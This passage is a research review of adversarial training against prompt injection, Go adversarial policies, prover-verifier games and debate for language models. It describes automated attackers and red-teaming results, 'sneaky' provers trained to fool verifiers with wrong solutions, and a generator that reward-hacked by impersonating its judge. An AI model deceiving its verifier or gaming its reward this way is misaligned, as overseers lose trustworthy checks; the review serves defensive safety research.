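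This result doesn't rule out forgetting, because an average can hide the loss of one defence, but it suggests that cycling was not severe enough to stop progress in this training run. A large language model may have enough capacity to keep many defences, and prompt injections vary so much that few old ones disappear from training completely.

### How much past opponents add

Wang and colleagues tested ARLAS with and without past attackers in training. On unseen web tasks, the agent trained against them leaked less information, whichever method had produced the attacker it faced. The table shows results for agents based on Google's 12-billion-weight Gemma 3 model on AgentDojo, a benchmark that none of the agents had trained on.

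| Agent | Attack success | Task success |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 6.3% | 24.4% |
| ARLAS | 5.4% | 25.8% |
| ARLAS without past attackers | 6.6% | 23.5% |
| SPAG, adapted to the same tasks | 5.4% | 26.2% |

The defender improved slightly when trained against past attackers and not at all without them. However, SPAG, an earlier self-play method without a pool, did as well as training with past attackers. SPAG also uses a different learning rule, so its result shows that other changes to training can have an effect of the same size, not that past attackers are useless. With a second model, Qwen3 14B, ARLAS reduced attack success from 1.6 to 1.4 per cent, but the starting rate was too low for any method to do much better than the others.

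Zhang and colleagues ran a more direct test. They trained four versions of their system, using past opponents for neither side, only the attacker, only the defender, or both. The three versions with past opponents used them in half of the attacked episodes. Each defender then faced the same 1,187 attacked tasks. The last column shows how often each version's attacker beat the original, untrained model, counting only tasks in which the agent reached an injection.

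| Who trained against past opponents | Safe completion | Attack success | Attacker's success against the original model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 51.7% | 28.5% | 57.4% |
| Defender only | 52.2% | 28.0% | 58.2% |
| Attacker only | 52.7% | 27.6% | 63.1% |
| Both | 54.1% | 26.4% | 65.7% |

The differences between the defenders are small. The best completed 28 more tasks safely than the worst, and the standard error of each safe-completion figure is about 1.4 percentage points. Zhang and colleagues call the differences descriptive because they trained each version only once. They later repeated the test with three evaluation seeds, which gave 52.9 per cent without past opponents and 54.8 per cent with them on both sides. These repeats used the same trained models, so they show that the gap wasn't due to chance in the testing, but they don't show that it would reappear in a new training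 run.

Zhang and colleagues also point out that the four versions gave the models different amounts of practice, because an episode against a frozen opponent trains only one model. The defender learned from half of the attacked episodes when only the attacker had past opponents, from three quarters when both sides did, and from all of them in the other two versions.

The fairest comparison for the defender is therefore between the first two rows, because it learned from every attacked episode in both. Training against past attackers added only five safely completed tasks out of 1,187. For the attacker, the matching comparison is between the first and third rows, because it learned from 90 per cent of the episodes in both. Training against past defenders raised its success rate against the original model by almost six percentage points. These comparisons are still imperfect because the opponent's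 amount of practice also changed, but they suggest that past opponents may help the attacker more than the defender, and that the defender then benefits from facing a stronger attacker. ARLAS trains the attacker against only the newest agent, so it would miss that benefit.

### The larger gain from refinement

A later stage of training helped Zhang and colleagues' defender far more. They ran attackers saved during the earlier training against two stronger models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, then trained the defender to imitate the examples in which those models finished the task safely. On average over three evaluation seeds, safe completion rose from 54.8 to 76.2 per cent, and attack success fell from 25.8 to 0.2 per cent.

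The saved attackers contributed to this gain as a source of examples rather than as opponents in a game. To measure their contribution, Zhang and colleagues varied the starting model and the attacks that the stronger models faced. All four combinations used 5,760 examples and the same amount of training.

| Starting model | Attacks used to collect examples | Safe completion | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
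| Original | Fixed templates | 59.0% | 15.0% |
| Original | Saved attackers | 67.0% | 6.0% |
| Trained against attackers | Fixed templates | 65.0% | 9.0% |
| Trained against attackers | Saved attackers | 75.4% | 0.3% |

The original model completed about 40 per cent of the tasks safely. Imitating stronger models raised that by nearly 20 percentage points, even without a trained attacker, and replacing the templates with saved attackers added another 8 to 10. The experiment has no version in which only the newest attacker collected the examples, so it shows that trained attackers work better than fixed templates but not whether keeping old attackers helps.

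The imitation stage also requires a stronger model that already resists the attacks. This is less of a problem for a small agent than for the most capable model available, which has no stronger teacher.

### What a pool of attackers can contain

Past attackers add little if they all attack in much the same way. Tava (2026), in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, trained an attacker against a defender in three runs of 12 rounds, always pairing their current versions. The attacker was rewarded only when it got a harmful answer from the defender. At regular intervals, it wrote eight attacks for each of 26 harmful requests. Tava converted the attacks into embeddings, lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning, and measured the average distance between attacks written for the same request.

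By the end, this distance was 37 to 39 per cent lower than for the untrained attacker. Over the same period, the attacker's first-attempt success rate against the original defender rose from almost zero to between 58 and 85 per cent of the requests. Its attacks also became longer, and longer attacks tend to have more similar embeddings. Among attacks of similar length, diversity fell by 28 to 32 per cent.

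One general approach grew from 14 per cent of successful attacks at the start of training to 63 per cent at the end. But its final share varied across the three runs, at 79, 63 and 32 per cent. Late checkpoints from a single run may therefore be close to duplicates, and checkpoints from different runs would give a defender more variety. Bansal and colleagues' simulated wrestlers differed between runs in a similar way.

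Diversity also rose before it fell in two of the runs, reaching 1.4 and 1.7 times its starting level within the first two updates. A pool that favours the most successful attackers, as Zhang and colleagues' does, could discard this early variety. The drawback of keeping it is that early attackers seldom succeed, and the defender learns less from attacks it already resists.

Tava's study doesn't show what caused the narrowing, because every run used the same training method and none had the attacker face past defenders or a frozen one. Tava also stopped training earlier than planned, partly because of the budget, after seeing that diversity had fallen below the chosen threshold. Stopping at that point makes the statistical results look somewhat stronger than they are.

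Wang and colleagues reported the opposite trend, with attacks becoming more diverse as training continued. The two findings are compatible because Tava measured the variety within one version of the attacker, while Wang and colleagues combined the attacks from all versions up to each round. If one attacker uses only approach A and the next uses only approach B, neither is varied, but a defender that trains against both must learn two defences. Keeping old attackers could therefore make up for some of the narrowing in each new one.

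Training against several defenders may also keep an attacker's attacks varied. Wallace and colleagues found that an attacker trained against a single defender often settled on a narrow class of attacks. When they trained an attacker against nine frozen defenders, it found attacks that worked on some but not others. This requires defenders that differ, so past versions of one defender may be less useful than models with different training.

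### New attackers against language models

A demanding test would freeze the finished defender and train new attackers against it from several starting points. ARLAS's tests don't do this. They include attackers from other methods, but those attackers had trained against different agents.

Zhang and colleagues took an attacker from the earlier training and continued its reinforcement learning against their finished defender, which stayed fixed. The attacker's success rate began at 0.36 per cent, peaked at 0.59 per cent (seven successful attacks) and then fell again.

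This is weaker evidence of security than it appears. An attacker that succeeds only about once in 280 attempts has trouble learning because it gets very little reward. AlphaStar's newly reset exploiters had the same difficulty against strong main agents. Zhang and colleagues' attacker also shared its base model with the defender and came from the same training run as the attackers used for refinement. The researchers acknowledge that attackers built on other models could expose weaknesses that theirs would miss.

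One of their own tests suggests this is a real problem. The test used AgentLAB, a benchmark with attack goals that the defender had not trained on. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 wrote the attacks and could revise each failed attack once.

| Defender | Success of saved attacker | Success of GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 41.3% | 37.4% |
| Trained against past and current attackers | 25.8% | 15.8% |
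| After refinement | 0.2% | 14.1% |

Refinement almost eliminated successful attacks by the familiar attacker, but it barely reduced those by GPT-5.4. The columns come from different sets of tasks, so the gap in the last row isn't entirely due to the change of attacker. Within the second column, most of the protection came from the adversarial training, although refinement did raise safe completion on these tasks from 70.4 to 77.1 per cent.

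Even familiar attackers succeeded on more tasks when they had repeated attempts. Zhang and colleagues gave four saved attackers two tries each at every task. The first try succeeded on 0.25 per cent of the tasks, but at least one of the eight tries succeeded on 5 per cent. A low average success rate per attempt can therefore understate the risk from a persistent attacker.

OpenAI's attacker is much stronger. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) reports that the attacker found a successful attack on GPT-5.1 in 84 per cent of scenarios from a public prompt-injection competition, compared with 13 per cent for human testers. OpenAI then used the attacker's attacks to train GPT-5.6, its newest model in July 2026. The table gives the main results for that model. A direct injection is text in the user's own message that tries to override the developer's instructions.

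| Attacks on GPT-5.6 | Success rate |
|---|---|
| GPT-Red's direct injections | 0.05% |
| GPT-Red in the competition scenarios | Below 4% |
| Human attacks saved from the competition | 0% |
| Attacks and task types held out of training | Between 11% and 50% |

To make the held-out tests hard, Wallace and colleagues trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half of a set of GPT-Red's attacks and kept the stronger half for testing. They also excluded some kinds of task from training entirely, including agentic coding. The training carried over to attacks the model had not seen, though not nearly as well as you would expect from the first three rows.

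In the competition scenarios, GPT-Red could try an attack on GPT-5.6, see the response and revise the attack. But it had been trained against models up to GPT-5.5. The reported results don't include an attacker trained against GPT-5.6. Such an attacker might find weaknesses that GPT-Red's existing methods miss.

Results from earlier models give some reason to expect that a defender trained against past attackers will still fail against a new one. OpenAI had been training each new model since GPT-5.3 on attacks from earlier versions of GPT-Red, yet the final GPT-Red broke nearly every model it faced, up to and including GPT-5.5. The final version also had more computation behind it than its predecessors, which may partly explain its success. Wallace and colleagues expect each more robust model to help train a stronger attacker, whose attacks can then improve the next model. This would bring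 steady progress without making any particular model secure against the attacker that follows it.

### Nine rounds of attack and defence in Go

Go is a cleaner test because it is zero-sum, its rules determine the winner, and a single strategy could in principle withstand every attacker.

*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) introduced attackers that beat KataGo, a program far stronger than any human player, although amateurs can beat the attackers. KataGo then trained with 0.08 per cent of its practice games starting from positions typical of the attack. It gradually became immune to the original attacker, but the attacker beat it again after further training. The attacker needed more computation for each gain in win rate than it had against the undefended program.

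Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tried a more systematic defence, which alternates between two steps:

1. Train the defender, with 18 per cent of its games against a frozen copy of the newest attacker and the rest against itself.
2. Freeze the defender and train the attacker against it until the attacker wins most games or reaches a limit on computation.

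The training ran for nine rounds. The defender didn't play old attackers again, but games from all earlier rounds stayed in its training data, so it kept training on its old defences.

This prevented forgetting. With even a little search, defenders reliably beat the attackers from all previous rounds, but they did not reliably beat new ones. The table shows results for the defender from round nine and for two versions of KataGo that had trained on typical attack positions. Search is measured by the number of simulated continuations the program considers before each move, and 64 are enough for superhuman play.

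| Defender | Attacker | Defender's search | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| After nine rounds | The round-nine attacker, trained against this defender | 65,536 | 42% |
| After nine rounds | New attacker | 512 | 81% |
| After nine rounds | The same new attacker | 4,096 | 4% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | New attacker with a different kind of attack | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Earlier attacker, trained further | 65,536 | 56% |

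The new attacker in the second row started from an early version of the original attacker and never played against the defenders from the intermediate rounds. Training it took less than 5 per cent of the computation used to train the defender, including KataGo's original training. More search protected the defender against this attacker and a second new one. But the round-nine attacker still won 42 per cent of its games against a defender with 16 times as much search.

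Almost all the successful attacks were variations on one weakness, in which the defender misjudges groups of stones that form a ring. People find the variations about equally easy to handle, but the defender apparently learned an answer to each one it met instead of a general rule for such groups. Neither kind of cycling explains these losses, because the defender had not forgotten how to beat the old attackers, and Go doesn't force a player to give up one defence to gain another.

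A pool of past opponents can't by itself prepare a defender for new variations of an attack, because it contains only the variations that earlier attackers found. The defender needs either new attackers that find other variations or a way of learning that carries over to them.

Tseng and colleagues found that training a Go program to defend against any fixed attacker took relatively little computation. Finding the attackers took 18 times as much as training the defender against them. They suggest that training against a large enough collection of attacks might eventually make a Go program secure, and that faster attack methods or PSRO could help build one, but they tested neither. Changing the network design didn't remove the weakness. When they trained a Go program with the transformer architecture, which language models also use, an attacker adapted to it won 78 per cent of the games.

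## Does training on a mixture of past provers make a verifier sound?

Verifiers trained on the solutions of past provers have become harder to fool from round to round, but no published experiment on prover-verifier training shows that training on past provers caused the improvement. A low error rate on the mixture doesn't make a verifier sound, because the verifier can still have a high error rate on one of those provers or on a new one.

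### A verifier whose only memory is its data

Kirchner and colleagues used school mathematics problems with known answers and two models of different sizes from the GPT-4 family. They split the problems into two halves, one for training the prover and one for the verifier. Each round has two steps:

1. The verifier starts from its initial weights and learns to score right solutions above wrong solutions to the same problem.
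2. The prover also starts from its initial weights and learns to write solutions for that verifier, half the time in the helpful role and half the time in the sneaky one.

The verifier's training solutions come from the untrained prover and from the trained provers of all earlier rounds. The trained provers contribute equal shares, each prover supplies as many right solutions as wrong ones, and the number of solutions per problem stays the same. Nothing else carries over between rounds, including the verifier's weights, so the verifier has to learn every trick again from these solutions. A verifier that kept its weights might still recognise an old trick after its examples were removed from the data.

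Kirchner and colleagues compared two main reward functions for the prover. The table shows the reward each one gives in the sneaky role. A solution is "convincing" if the verifier scores it above the average for a batch of solutions to the same problem.

| Sneaky prover's solution | First reward | Second reward |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong and convincing | Positive, rising with the score | The verifier's score |
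| Wrong and unconvincing | −1 | The verifier's score |
| Right and convincing | Negative, falling as the score rises | −2 |
| Right and unconvincing | −1 | −2 |

Almost every score is above −2, so the second reward favors even a clumsy wrong solution over a right one. The first reward penalizes clumsy solutions whether they are right or wrong, which encourages the prover to be convincing from the start, and it gave better results.

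### New attackers against each verifier

With the first reward, the sneaky prover needed more training in each round before its wrong solutions scored as high as the helpful prover's right ones. Sharing one network between the two roles could have caused this, so Kirchner and colleagues froze the verifiers and trained separate provers that played only the sneaky role. Most of the prompt-injection studies lack such a test.

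The verifiers faced three kinds of attacker, one for each of the two rewards and one rewarded only with the verifier's score. Verifiers a hundredth of the prover's size, measured by pretraining compute, withstood all three for 8,000 training steps in every round after the first. Verifiers a thousandth of the prover's size still fell to two of the three attackers until round 4, although the attacks generally took longer in later rounds.

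An attacker trained with either of the two main rewards succeeded only if it was wrong 95 per cent of the time and its wrong solutions scored as high on average as the helpful prover's right ones. An attacker that fooled the verifier on a third of the problems would probably have counted as a failure. The results therefore measure how much work it takes to break a verifier completely, not how many wrong solutions an unbroken verifier accepts. All the attackers also came from the same model family as the training provers.

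Kirchner and colleagues also measured best-of-n accuracy. They took n solutions from the latest helpful prover, half of them correct, and checked whether the one the verifier scored highest was correct. Accuracy rose over the rounds. But they tested each verifier on solutions from its own round's prover, so some of the rise may have come from provers that wrote clearer solutions.

In the main human evaluation, 75 contractors had 45 seconds to judge each solution, and they became more accurate on the helpful prover's solutions as training went on. In a smaller pilot, ten contractors judged the sneaky prover's solutions, and their accuracy fell over the training rounds. They saw the rounds in order over about a month, so tiredness could explain the fall, though practice would have tended to raise accuracy. If the fall is real, the wrong solutions that still fooled the verifier were also the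 hardest for people to spot.

Even with a mixture of past provers, the method failed when the verifier was very small or as large as the prover. With a verifier a ten-thousandth of the prover's size, training became unstable and the solutions degenerated into repetitive nonsense. A verifier as large as the prover did not become more robust over the rounds. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that a very small verifier can't check the work at all, and that a prover can more easily predict the mistakes of a verifier like itself, though they could not rule out badly chosen settings as the cause.

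### Style instead of mathematics

Under the second reward, attacks became easier for a while. The number of steps the sneaky prover needed fell from round 1 to round 3 and rose again only from round 5. This looks like forgetting, but the verifier was training on all the earlier provers at the time.

Kirchner and colleagues suggest another cause. Under this reward, the helpful and sneaky roles quickly develop different writing styles. Helpful solutions are mostly right and sneaky ones mostly wrong, so a verifier can do well in training by recognising the style. To test how visible the difference was, they trained a very small network to guess which role had written a solution. With the first reward, the network could tell the roles apart almost perfectly by the end of the first round but hardly at all in the last. With the second, it could tell them apart throughout.

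Old data can make this problem last longer. Suppose every correct solution in round 1 has numbered steps and no wrong one does, but in round 2 the sneaky prover numbers its steps too. Accepting every numbered solution is right half the time in round 2, so a verifier trained only on that round gains nothing from looking at the numbers. On an equal mixture of both rounds, the same rule is right 75 per cent of the time. The mixture still contains wrong numbered solutions, so a capable verifier can learn to check the mathematics, but it gains less accuracy from doing so than it would with the newest data alone.

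### Was the mixture responsible?

Kirchner and colleagues report no comparison with a verifier trained on only the newest prover. They tuned the share given to past rounds using a verifier a thousandth of the prover's size, and judged the settings by whether robustness rose from round to round, so the rise at that size is partly a product of the selection. The results for larger verifiers are better evidence that the whole procedure works, because those verifiers used the same shares without further tuning. But these results don't separate the effect of training on old provers from the effect of repeated rounds.

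The nearest comparison comes from a different kind of training. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, studied reward models, which score a language model's answers by how much people would like them. The language model learns to raise its score, sometimes by exploiting the reward model's mistakes. Researchers then collect judgements of the new answers, train a fresh reward model and repeat. Wolf and colleagues ran four rounds, with a much larger model standing in for the human judges, and trained the reward model on one of three sets of data:

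- the newest round only
- a sample from all rounds, the same size as one round
- everything from all rounds

All three did much better than a single round. Keeping the data from every round was clearly best, while the equal-sized sample was only slightly better than the newest round alone. By the fourth round the full set was four times as large, so most of its advantage probably came from having more data. Kirchner and colleagues kept the amount of data constant, so their mixture is more like the equal-sized sample. But Wolf and colleagues' language model had no sneaky role, and four rounds leave little time for old mistakes to return.

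Replaying old data can also fail to prevent a decline in accuracy. *SPC* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) trained a critic to judge single steps of a mathematical argument, pitting it against a generator that turned right steps into wrong ones. After one round, the critic's average accuracy on the ProcessBench benchmark rose from 70.8 to 76.8 per cent. The second round combined the first round's data with new games between the updated generator and the updated critic, and accuracy fell to 72.0 per cent.

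The updated generator had won only 13.2 per cent of those games. When Chen and colleagues matched it against the original critic instead, it won 32.5 per cent. Training the original critic on the new games and the first round's data brought accuracy to 77.7 per cent. Both versions of the experiment replayed old data, so replay can't explain the difference. The past critic was useful here because it was a weaker opponent. The generator fooled it more often, which produced more examples of successful deception.

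Average accuracy is also a poor guide to soundness. The table breaks down the critic's results on two other benchmarks, PRM800K and DeltaBench.

| Critic | PRM800K: right steps accepted | PRM800K: errors caught | DeltaBench: right steps accepted | DeltaBench: errors caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the games | 67.8% | 74.2% | 45.9% | 64.0% |
| After round 1 | 59.4% | 86.1% | 68.4% | 49.3% |
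| After round 2 | 74.8% | 76.9% | 68.2% | 52.8% |

On DeltaBench, adversarial training raised the critic's average accuracy from 54.9 to 60.5 per cent. But the final critic caught fewer errors than the version without adversarial training, so it was less sound. DeltaBench includes long solutions by reasoning models, which were unfamiliar to the critic, as it had trained on short ones.

Kirchner and colleagues' helpful prover solved fewer problems than a model trained only to get the right answer, because its solutions also had to be easy to check. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) splits the prover's job between two models. A solver learns to find the answer and is then frozen, and a translator rewrites its solution in a form that the verifier can check. A sneaky translator argues for a wrong answer. The translator and the verifier restart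 from their initial weights in each round, but as in the earlier game, the verifier trains on stored solutions from all rounds so far.

On 1,024 test problems, the translated solutions were right 56.9 per cent of the time, compared with 57.0 per cent for the solver alone and 22.3 per cent for Kim and Lee's reproduction of the original game. The reproduced prover had no chance to reason before writing its solution, which may partly explain its lower accuracy.

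These figures describe the translator, and there is less evidence about the verifier. The sneaky translator needed more steps to succeed in round 2 than in round 1. In round 4 of the reproduced game, the sneaky prover failed to match the helpful prover's scores even after eight passes through the data, and Kim and Lee stopped there. As with AlphaStar's exploiters, the failure may mean only that the prover had stopped finding new tricks. Kim and Lee didn't vary the mixture either, so the effect of old solutions hasn't been measured in either version of the game.

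### What an average can hide

Even a mixture that works as intended controls only an average. Let e_k be the share of prover k's wrong solutions that the verifier accepts, and w_k that prover's weight in the mixture. The verifier's average error is

ē = w₁·e₁ + w₂·e₂ + … + w_K·e_K.

No term can be larger than the sum, so the error on any one prover is at most

e_k ≤ ē / w_k.

With 20 equally weighted provers and an average error of 1 per cent, the verifier could accept 20 per cent of one prover's wrong solutions and none from the other 19. A larger pool makes this worse. With 100 provers and the same average error, the verifier could accept all of one prover's wrong solutions.

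When past provers are weighted unequally, a limit on the verifier's average error allows more error on some provers than on others. Kim and Lee give each round twice the weight of the one before. The table shows the results of equal weighting and of Kim and Lee's rule for provers from rounds 0 to 8, again with an average error of 1 per cent.

| Prover's round | Highest possible error, equal weights | Highest possible error, doubling weights |
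|---|---|---|
| 8 (newest) | 9% | 2% |
| 7 | 9% | 4% |
| 6 | 9% | 8% |
| 5 | 9% | 16% |
| 4 | 9% | 32% |
| 3 | 9% | 64% |
| 0, 1 and 2 | 9% | 100% |

Doubling gives closer control over the newest provers but none over the oldest three. That may be sensible if the old provers' tricks are weak, but it leaves the verifier open to the cycle that the mixture is supposed to prevent.

The verifier's average error on the pool does not limit its error on a prover outside the pool. Suppose a past prover used a certain false theorem in one of every 100 wrong solutions, and the verifier accepted those solutions but rejected all the other wrong ones. Its error on that prover is 1 per cent. A new prover can fool it every time just by using the same false theorem in every solution.

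Hammond and Adam-Day (2024), in *Neural Interactive Proofs*, make the same distinction between expected loss, the average over problems, and worst-case loss, the loss on the single worst problem. They prove that a verifier and prover form a valid proof system when they reach an approximate equilibrium of a game scored by worst-case loss. In a valid proof system, right claims usually pass and wrong ones usually fail whatever the prover does. The verifier commits to its strategy first in this equilibrium, and the prover responds to it. The verifier also moves first in Kirchner and colleagues' theorem. Both theorems are therefore about how the verifier does against the prover's best reply, while a mixture of past provers contains replies to earlier verifiers.

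Hammond and Adam-Day show that minimising a verifier's average error also comes close to minimising its worst-case error if two conditions hold. The worst error in the training data must be close to the worst error overall, and the verifier with the lowest average error must also have close to the lowest achievable worst error on that data. They note that these conditions do not always hold. A prover that searches for the verifier's weaknesses makes the first condition especially hard to meet.

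Their main experiment used language models to decide whether a Python program met its specification. Half the programs contained a bug, typically a change of about seven characters. GPT-4o acted as the prover and the smaller GPT-4o mini as the verifier. In each of eight rounds, they trained both models from scratch on records of all earlier rounds. The two best conversation formats beat a verifier trained alone by around 11 per cent in accuracy.

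To estimate the worst case, they ran each test item ten times and counted the items the verifier got wrong every time. Most arrangements did much better on this count than the verifier alone, and the best let the verifier question two provers separately. The count can miss serious weaknesses, though. If the verifier is wrong about an item 80 per cent of the time, it will be wrong in all ten runs with probability 0.8¹⁰, or about 11 per cent, so the item will usually not be counted. The test also used the same provers as training, so it did not search for provers that would mislead the verifier more.

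### How much data soundness requires

Learning theory gives a more exact account of the difference. Balcan, Blum and colleagues (2025), in *On Learning Verifiers and Implications to Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, start with a set H of candidate verifiers, one of which is always right. They first ask only for a low error rate on solutions from the same source as the training data. With probability at least 1 − δ, any candidate that fits all the training solutions has an error rate below ε if their number is at least

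(1/ε) · (ln|H| + ln(1/δ)).

For a million candidate verifiers, an error rate of 1 per cent and 95 per cent confidence, the formula gives about 1,700 solutions, each labelled with its first wrong step, if there is one. The formula applies to solutions drawn from a mixture of past provers.

The guarantee no longer holds when the source changes, and Balcan and colleagues point out that the verifier's own feedback can change it. A model told that its fifth step was rejected will try other fifth steps until one passes. If the verifier accepts 1 per cent of wrong solutions and the attempts are independent, the probability that at least one of 100 wrong solutions passes is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63 per cent. Training a prover against the verifier finds such solutions far more efficiently. The theory therefore predicts the result for the prompt-injection defenders, which resisted attackers they had trained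 against much better than unfamiliar ones.

Balcan and colleagues then ask for a verifier that, on most problems, rejects every wrong solution, wherever it came from. The amount of training data needed depends on how many right solutions each problem has. If there are only a few and the learner sees them all, the same formula holds, with problems counted instead of solutions. The learner can treat any departure from the known right solutions as an error. This suits a puzzle with one route to the answer better than ordinary mathematics, where a valid proof can take many forms.

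If each problem has many right solutions and the learner sees one at random, the number of examples needed can grow in proportion to |H| instead of its logarithm. The proof uses a case like one with a million kinds of argument, all valid except one, and training data that contain only valid arguments. A verifier that accepts at least half of the valid kinds has to accept many that it has never seen. After 250,000 examples, the chance that it also accepts the invalid kind is still at least one in three. But if the candidates differ only in which of n axioms they allow, the number of examples needed grows with n, although there are 2ⁿ candidates.

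The million-argument case also shows why an adversary helps. One labelled example of the invalid kind would be enough to correct the verifier, and a sneaky prover has an incentive to find one. *Verify to Amplify* (2026) gives a result that fits this adversarial setting better, because it lets solutions arrive in any order, even one chosen by an opponent. It shows that a learner using majority votes makes a number of mistakes that grows only with the logarithm of |H|, the number of candidates. The standard method keeps every candidate that has been right about all past solutions and follows the majority of them. Each time the majority is wrong, the learner discards at least half of the remaining candidates. A million candidates therefore allow at most 19 mistakes, including mistakes on new provers.

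This is the strongest theoretical argument for keeping past provers, but it requires more than training on a mixture of them. The method discards a candidate verifier after a single error on an old solution, while ordinary training allows a few errors on old provers if that lowers the average loss. The method also requires a candidate that judges every solution correctly, and none exists in the game where a verifier can look for only one of two errors.

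The 19 mistakes can include accepting wrong solutions. *Verify to Amplify* proves that if the learner must never accept a wrong solution, then for some sets of candidates it can make as many as |H| − 1 mistakes, all rejections of correct solutions. Requiring a verifier to be sound from the start can therefore make it useless for a very long time.

### Weighting by the worst case

One way to address the problem of averages is to train on whichever past prover fools the verifier most. The verifier then minimises the largest e_k instead of the weighted sum. Anytime PSRO's update, which here multiplies each prover's weight by exp(η·e_k), can approach this gradually.

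If the verifier again has an error of 20 per cent on one of the 20 provers and zero on the others, and η is 10, one update raises that prover's weight from 5 to 28 per cent. A second raises it to 74 per cent if the verifier hasn't improved. Once the largest error is down to 1 per cent, the verifier accepts at most 1 per cent of the wrong solutions from any prover in the pool, and so from any mixture of them. This is a stronger guarantee than an average error of 1 per cent, which still allows an error of 20 per cent on one prover.

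Checking the new limit requires many solutions. If a verifier rejects 300 fresh wrong solutions in a row from one prover, researchers can be 95 per cent confident that it accepts less than about 1 per cent of that prover's wrong solutions. Testing twenty provers this way takes 6,000 solutions, all to problems the verifier hasn't trained on. Researchers also need to count how many correct solutions the verifier rejects.

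Worst-case weighting still does not account for provers outside the pool. The verifier can also keep accepting the false theorem that appears in one solution out of 100, because its error on that prover is already as low as 1 per cent. Researchers could expose the false theorem by weighting types of error instead of provers, but only after someone had identified it as a type. In their theory, Hammond and Adam-Day also add an adversary that chooses the problems on which the verifier does worst, but they did not use it in their experiments.

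Another option is to combine old verifiers instead of old provers. Balcan and colleagues' method for the hard case accepts a solution only if every candidate verifier that fits the data accepts it. Wolf and colleagues tested a similar, practical method, in which the language model's reward was the lowest score from any reward model so far. With the larger of their two reward-model sizes, this did almost as well as training one reward model on all the data. In a prover-verifier game, a wrong solution would have to pass every saved verifier, but so would a right one. If five verifiers each reject 5 per cent of right solutions independently, together they reject 23 per cent.

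### Old solutions need the right labels

All these methods assume researchers know which old solutions are wrong. Kirchner and colleagues had the answer to every problem, so a program could label each solution by comparing its final answer with the known one. They expect their method to be less useful where such answers are too hard or expensive to get.

If the answers aren't known and the verifier's own verdicts are used as labels, its mistakes stay in the training pool. Suppose it reads 1,000 wrong solutions and accepts 100. Those 100 enter the pool labeled as right, and they are the ones that contain a successful trick. The bad labels would disappear after one round if the next verifier trained only on the newest prover, but a permanent pool replays them in every later round, so each new verifier learns from the start to accept the trick.

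Leaving out the verifier's mistakes causes a different problem, because the record of all past rounds then lacks the deceptions that worked. This happened in Hammond and Adam-Day's first version, which trained only on conversations in which the verifier had reached the right verdict. They then replaced the verifier's verdict with the true label in some of the conversations. This had a small, mixed effect on average accuracy, but worst-case performance, measured by the number of items the verifier always got wrong, improved in every arrangement they tested.

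Labelling solutions by checking them against a known final answer can still mislead a verifier, because a correct answer doesn't show that the reasoning is sound. One of Kim and Lee's examples asks how many books a library lent over two days, with 42 on the first day and three times as many on the second. The faithful translator's solution from round 8 works out 42 and 126, then gives the answer as 168 without adding them. The sneaky translator's solution has the same two steps but answers 126. Only the first is labelled correct, so a verifier that learns from them has to do the missing addition itself to tell them apart. It also learns that a missing step is acceptable, which could be dangerous on a problem where it can't work out that step.

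Chen and colleagues label individual steps without human help. Another model tries to finish the solution several times each from the original step and the altered one. They label the altered step wrong if the model succeeds at least 75 per cent of the time from the original step and never from the altered one. This rule misses errors that the model can recover from. It can also mislabel a valid step that is hard to continue. If the model would succeed 20 per cent of the time after such a step, eight attempts would all fail with probability 0.8⁸, or about 17 per cent.

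Bad labels do the most damage under worst-case weighting. If 5 per cent of the solutions labelled wrong for one prover are actually correct, a perfect verifier will appear to have a 5 per cent error rate on them. The program will keep raising that prover's weight, and the verifier can lower its measured error only by learning to reject correct solutions. Researchers who keep old solutions need to check a sample of the labels before they increase a prover's weight, starting with those that differ from the verifier's judgement.

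## Do debaters cycle, and would past opponents help them?

Only one debate experiment has looked for cycling, and it found no clear sign of it. No published experiment appears to have trained debaters against a pool of past debaters, so the case for a pool is mostly theoretical. The main reason for caution is that debaters are trained to persuade a judge. Facing past opponents can bring them closer to the equilibrium of that contest, but if the judge is easy to fool, the equilibrium strategy may be to fool it.

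### Debate in front of a frozen judge

Kenton and colleagues used debate to reduce reward hacking, in which a model raises its score by exploiting mistakes in the scoring instead of doing the task better. A single Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model played both generator and critic, and the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite judged. The judge could solve about 66 per cent of the mathematics problems by itself. The generator started slightly below that and soon passed it.

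They compared debate with two ways of training the generator alone. One rewarded it for convincing the judge, and the other for getting the right answer, which gives a rough ceiling on performance.

| Training | Peak accuracy on held-out problems | Runs |
|---|---|---|
| Generator alone, rewarded by the judge | 72.6% | 3 |
| Generator and critic, rewarded by the judge | 74.7% | 4 |
| Generator alone, rewarded for right answers | 77.3% | 1 |

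Debate therefore recovered 2.1 of the 4.7 percentage points between the judge's rewards and the ceiling, or 45 per cent. That share is uncertain because the ceiling comes from a single run. If the ceiling were one point lower or higher, the share would be 57 or 37 per cent respectively.

The results after the peak matter more. Without a critic, the generator learned to add text that impersonated the judge or an opponent, and about 90 per cent of its solutions did this by 30 per cent of the way through training. Its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. With a critic, accuracy stayed near its peak, and the judge's verdicts matched the truth for much longer. On tasks without known answers, nobody can tell when accuracy has peaked, so a method that keeps it near the peak is more useful than the two-point difference suggests.

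Kenton and colleagues had to keep the game in balance to get this result. They cut the learning rate to a quarter of the baseline's for stability. They also limited the critic to 50, 100 or 150 words, depending on the run. Without a limit, its critiques grew longer and it won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured long critiques. The limits did not make the critic honest. Its usual prompt told it to confirm correct solutions, and it often did early in training, but by the end it rarely conceded anything.

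### What neighbouring checkpoints can reveal

Kenton and colleagues looked for cycling in the run with a 100-word limit. They matched each generator with the critic from the same point in training, and with critics from 5 per cent of training earlier and later. Against a fixed critic, later generators won more often until about 40 per cent of the way through training. Against a fixed generator, later critics did better until about 25 per cent. After that, being newer gave neither side a consistent advantage.

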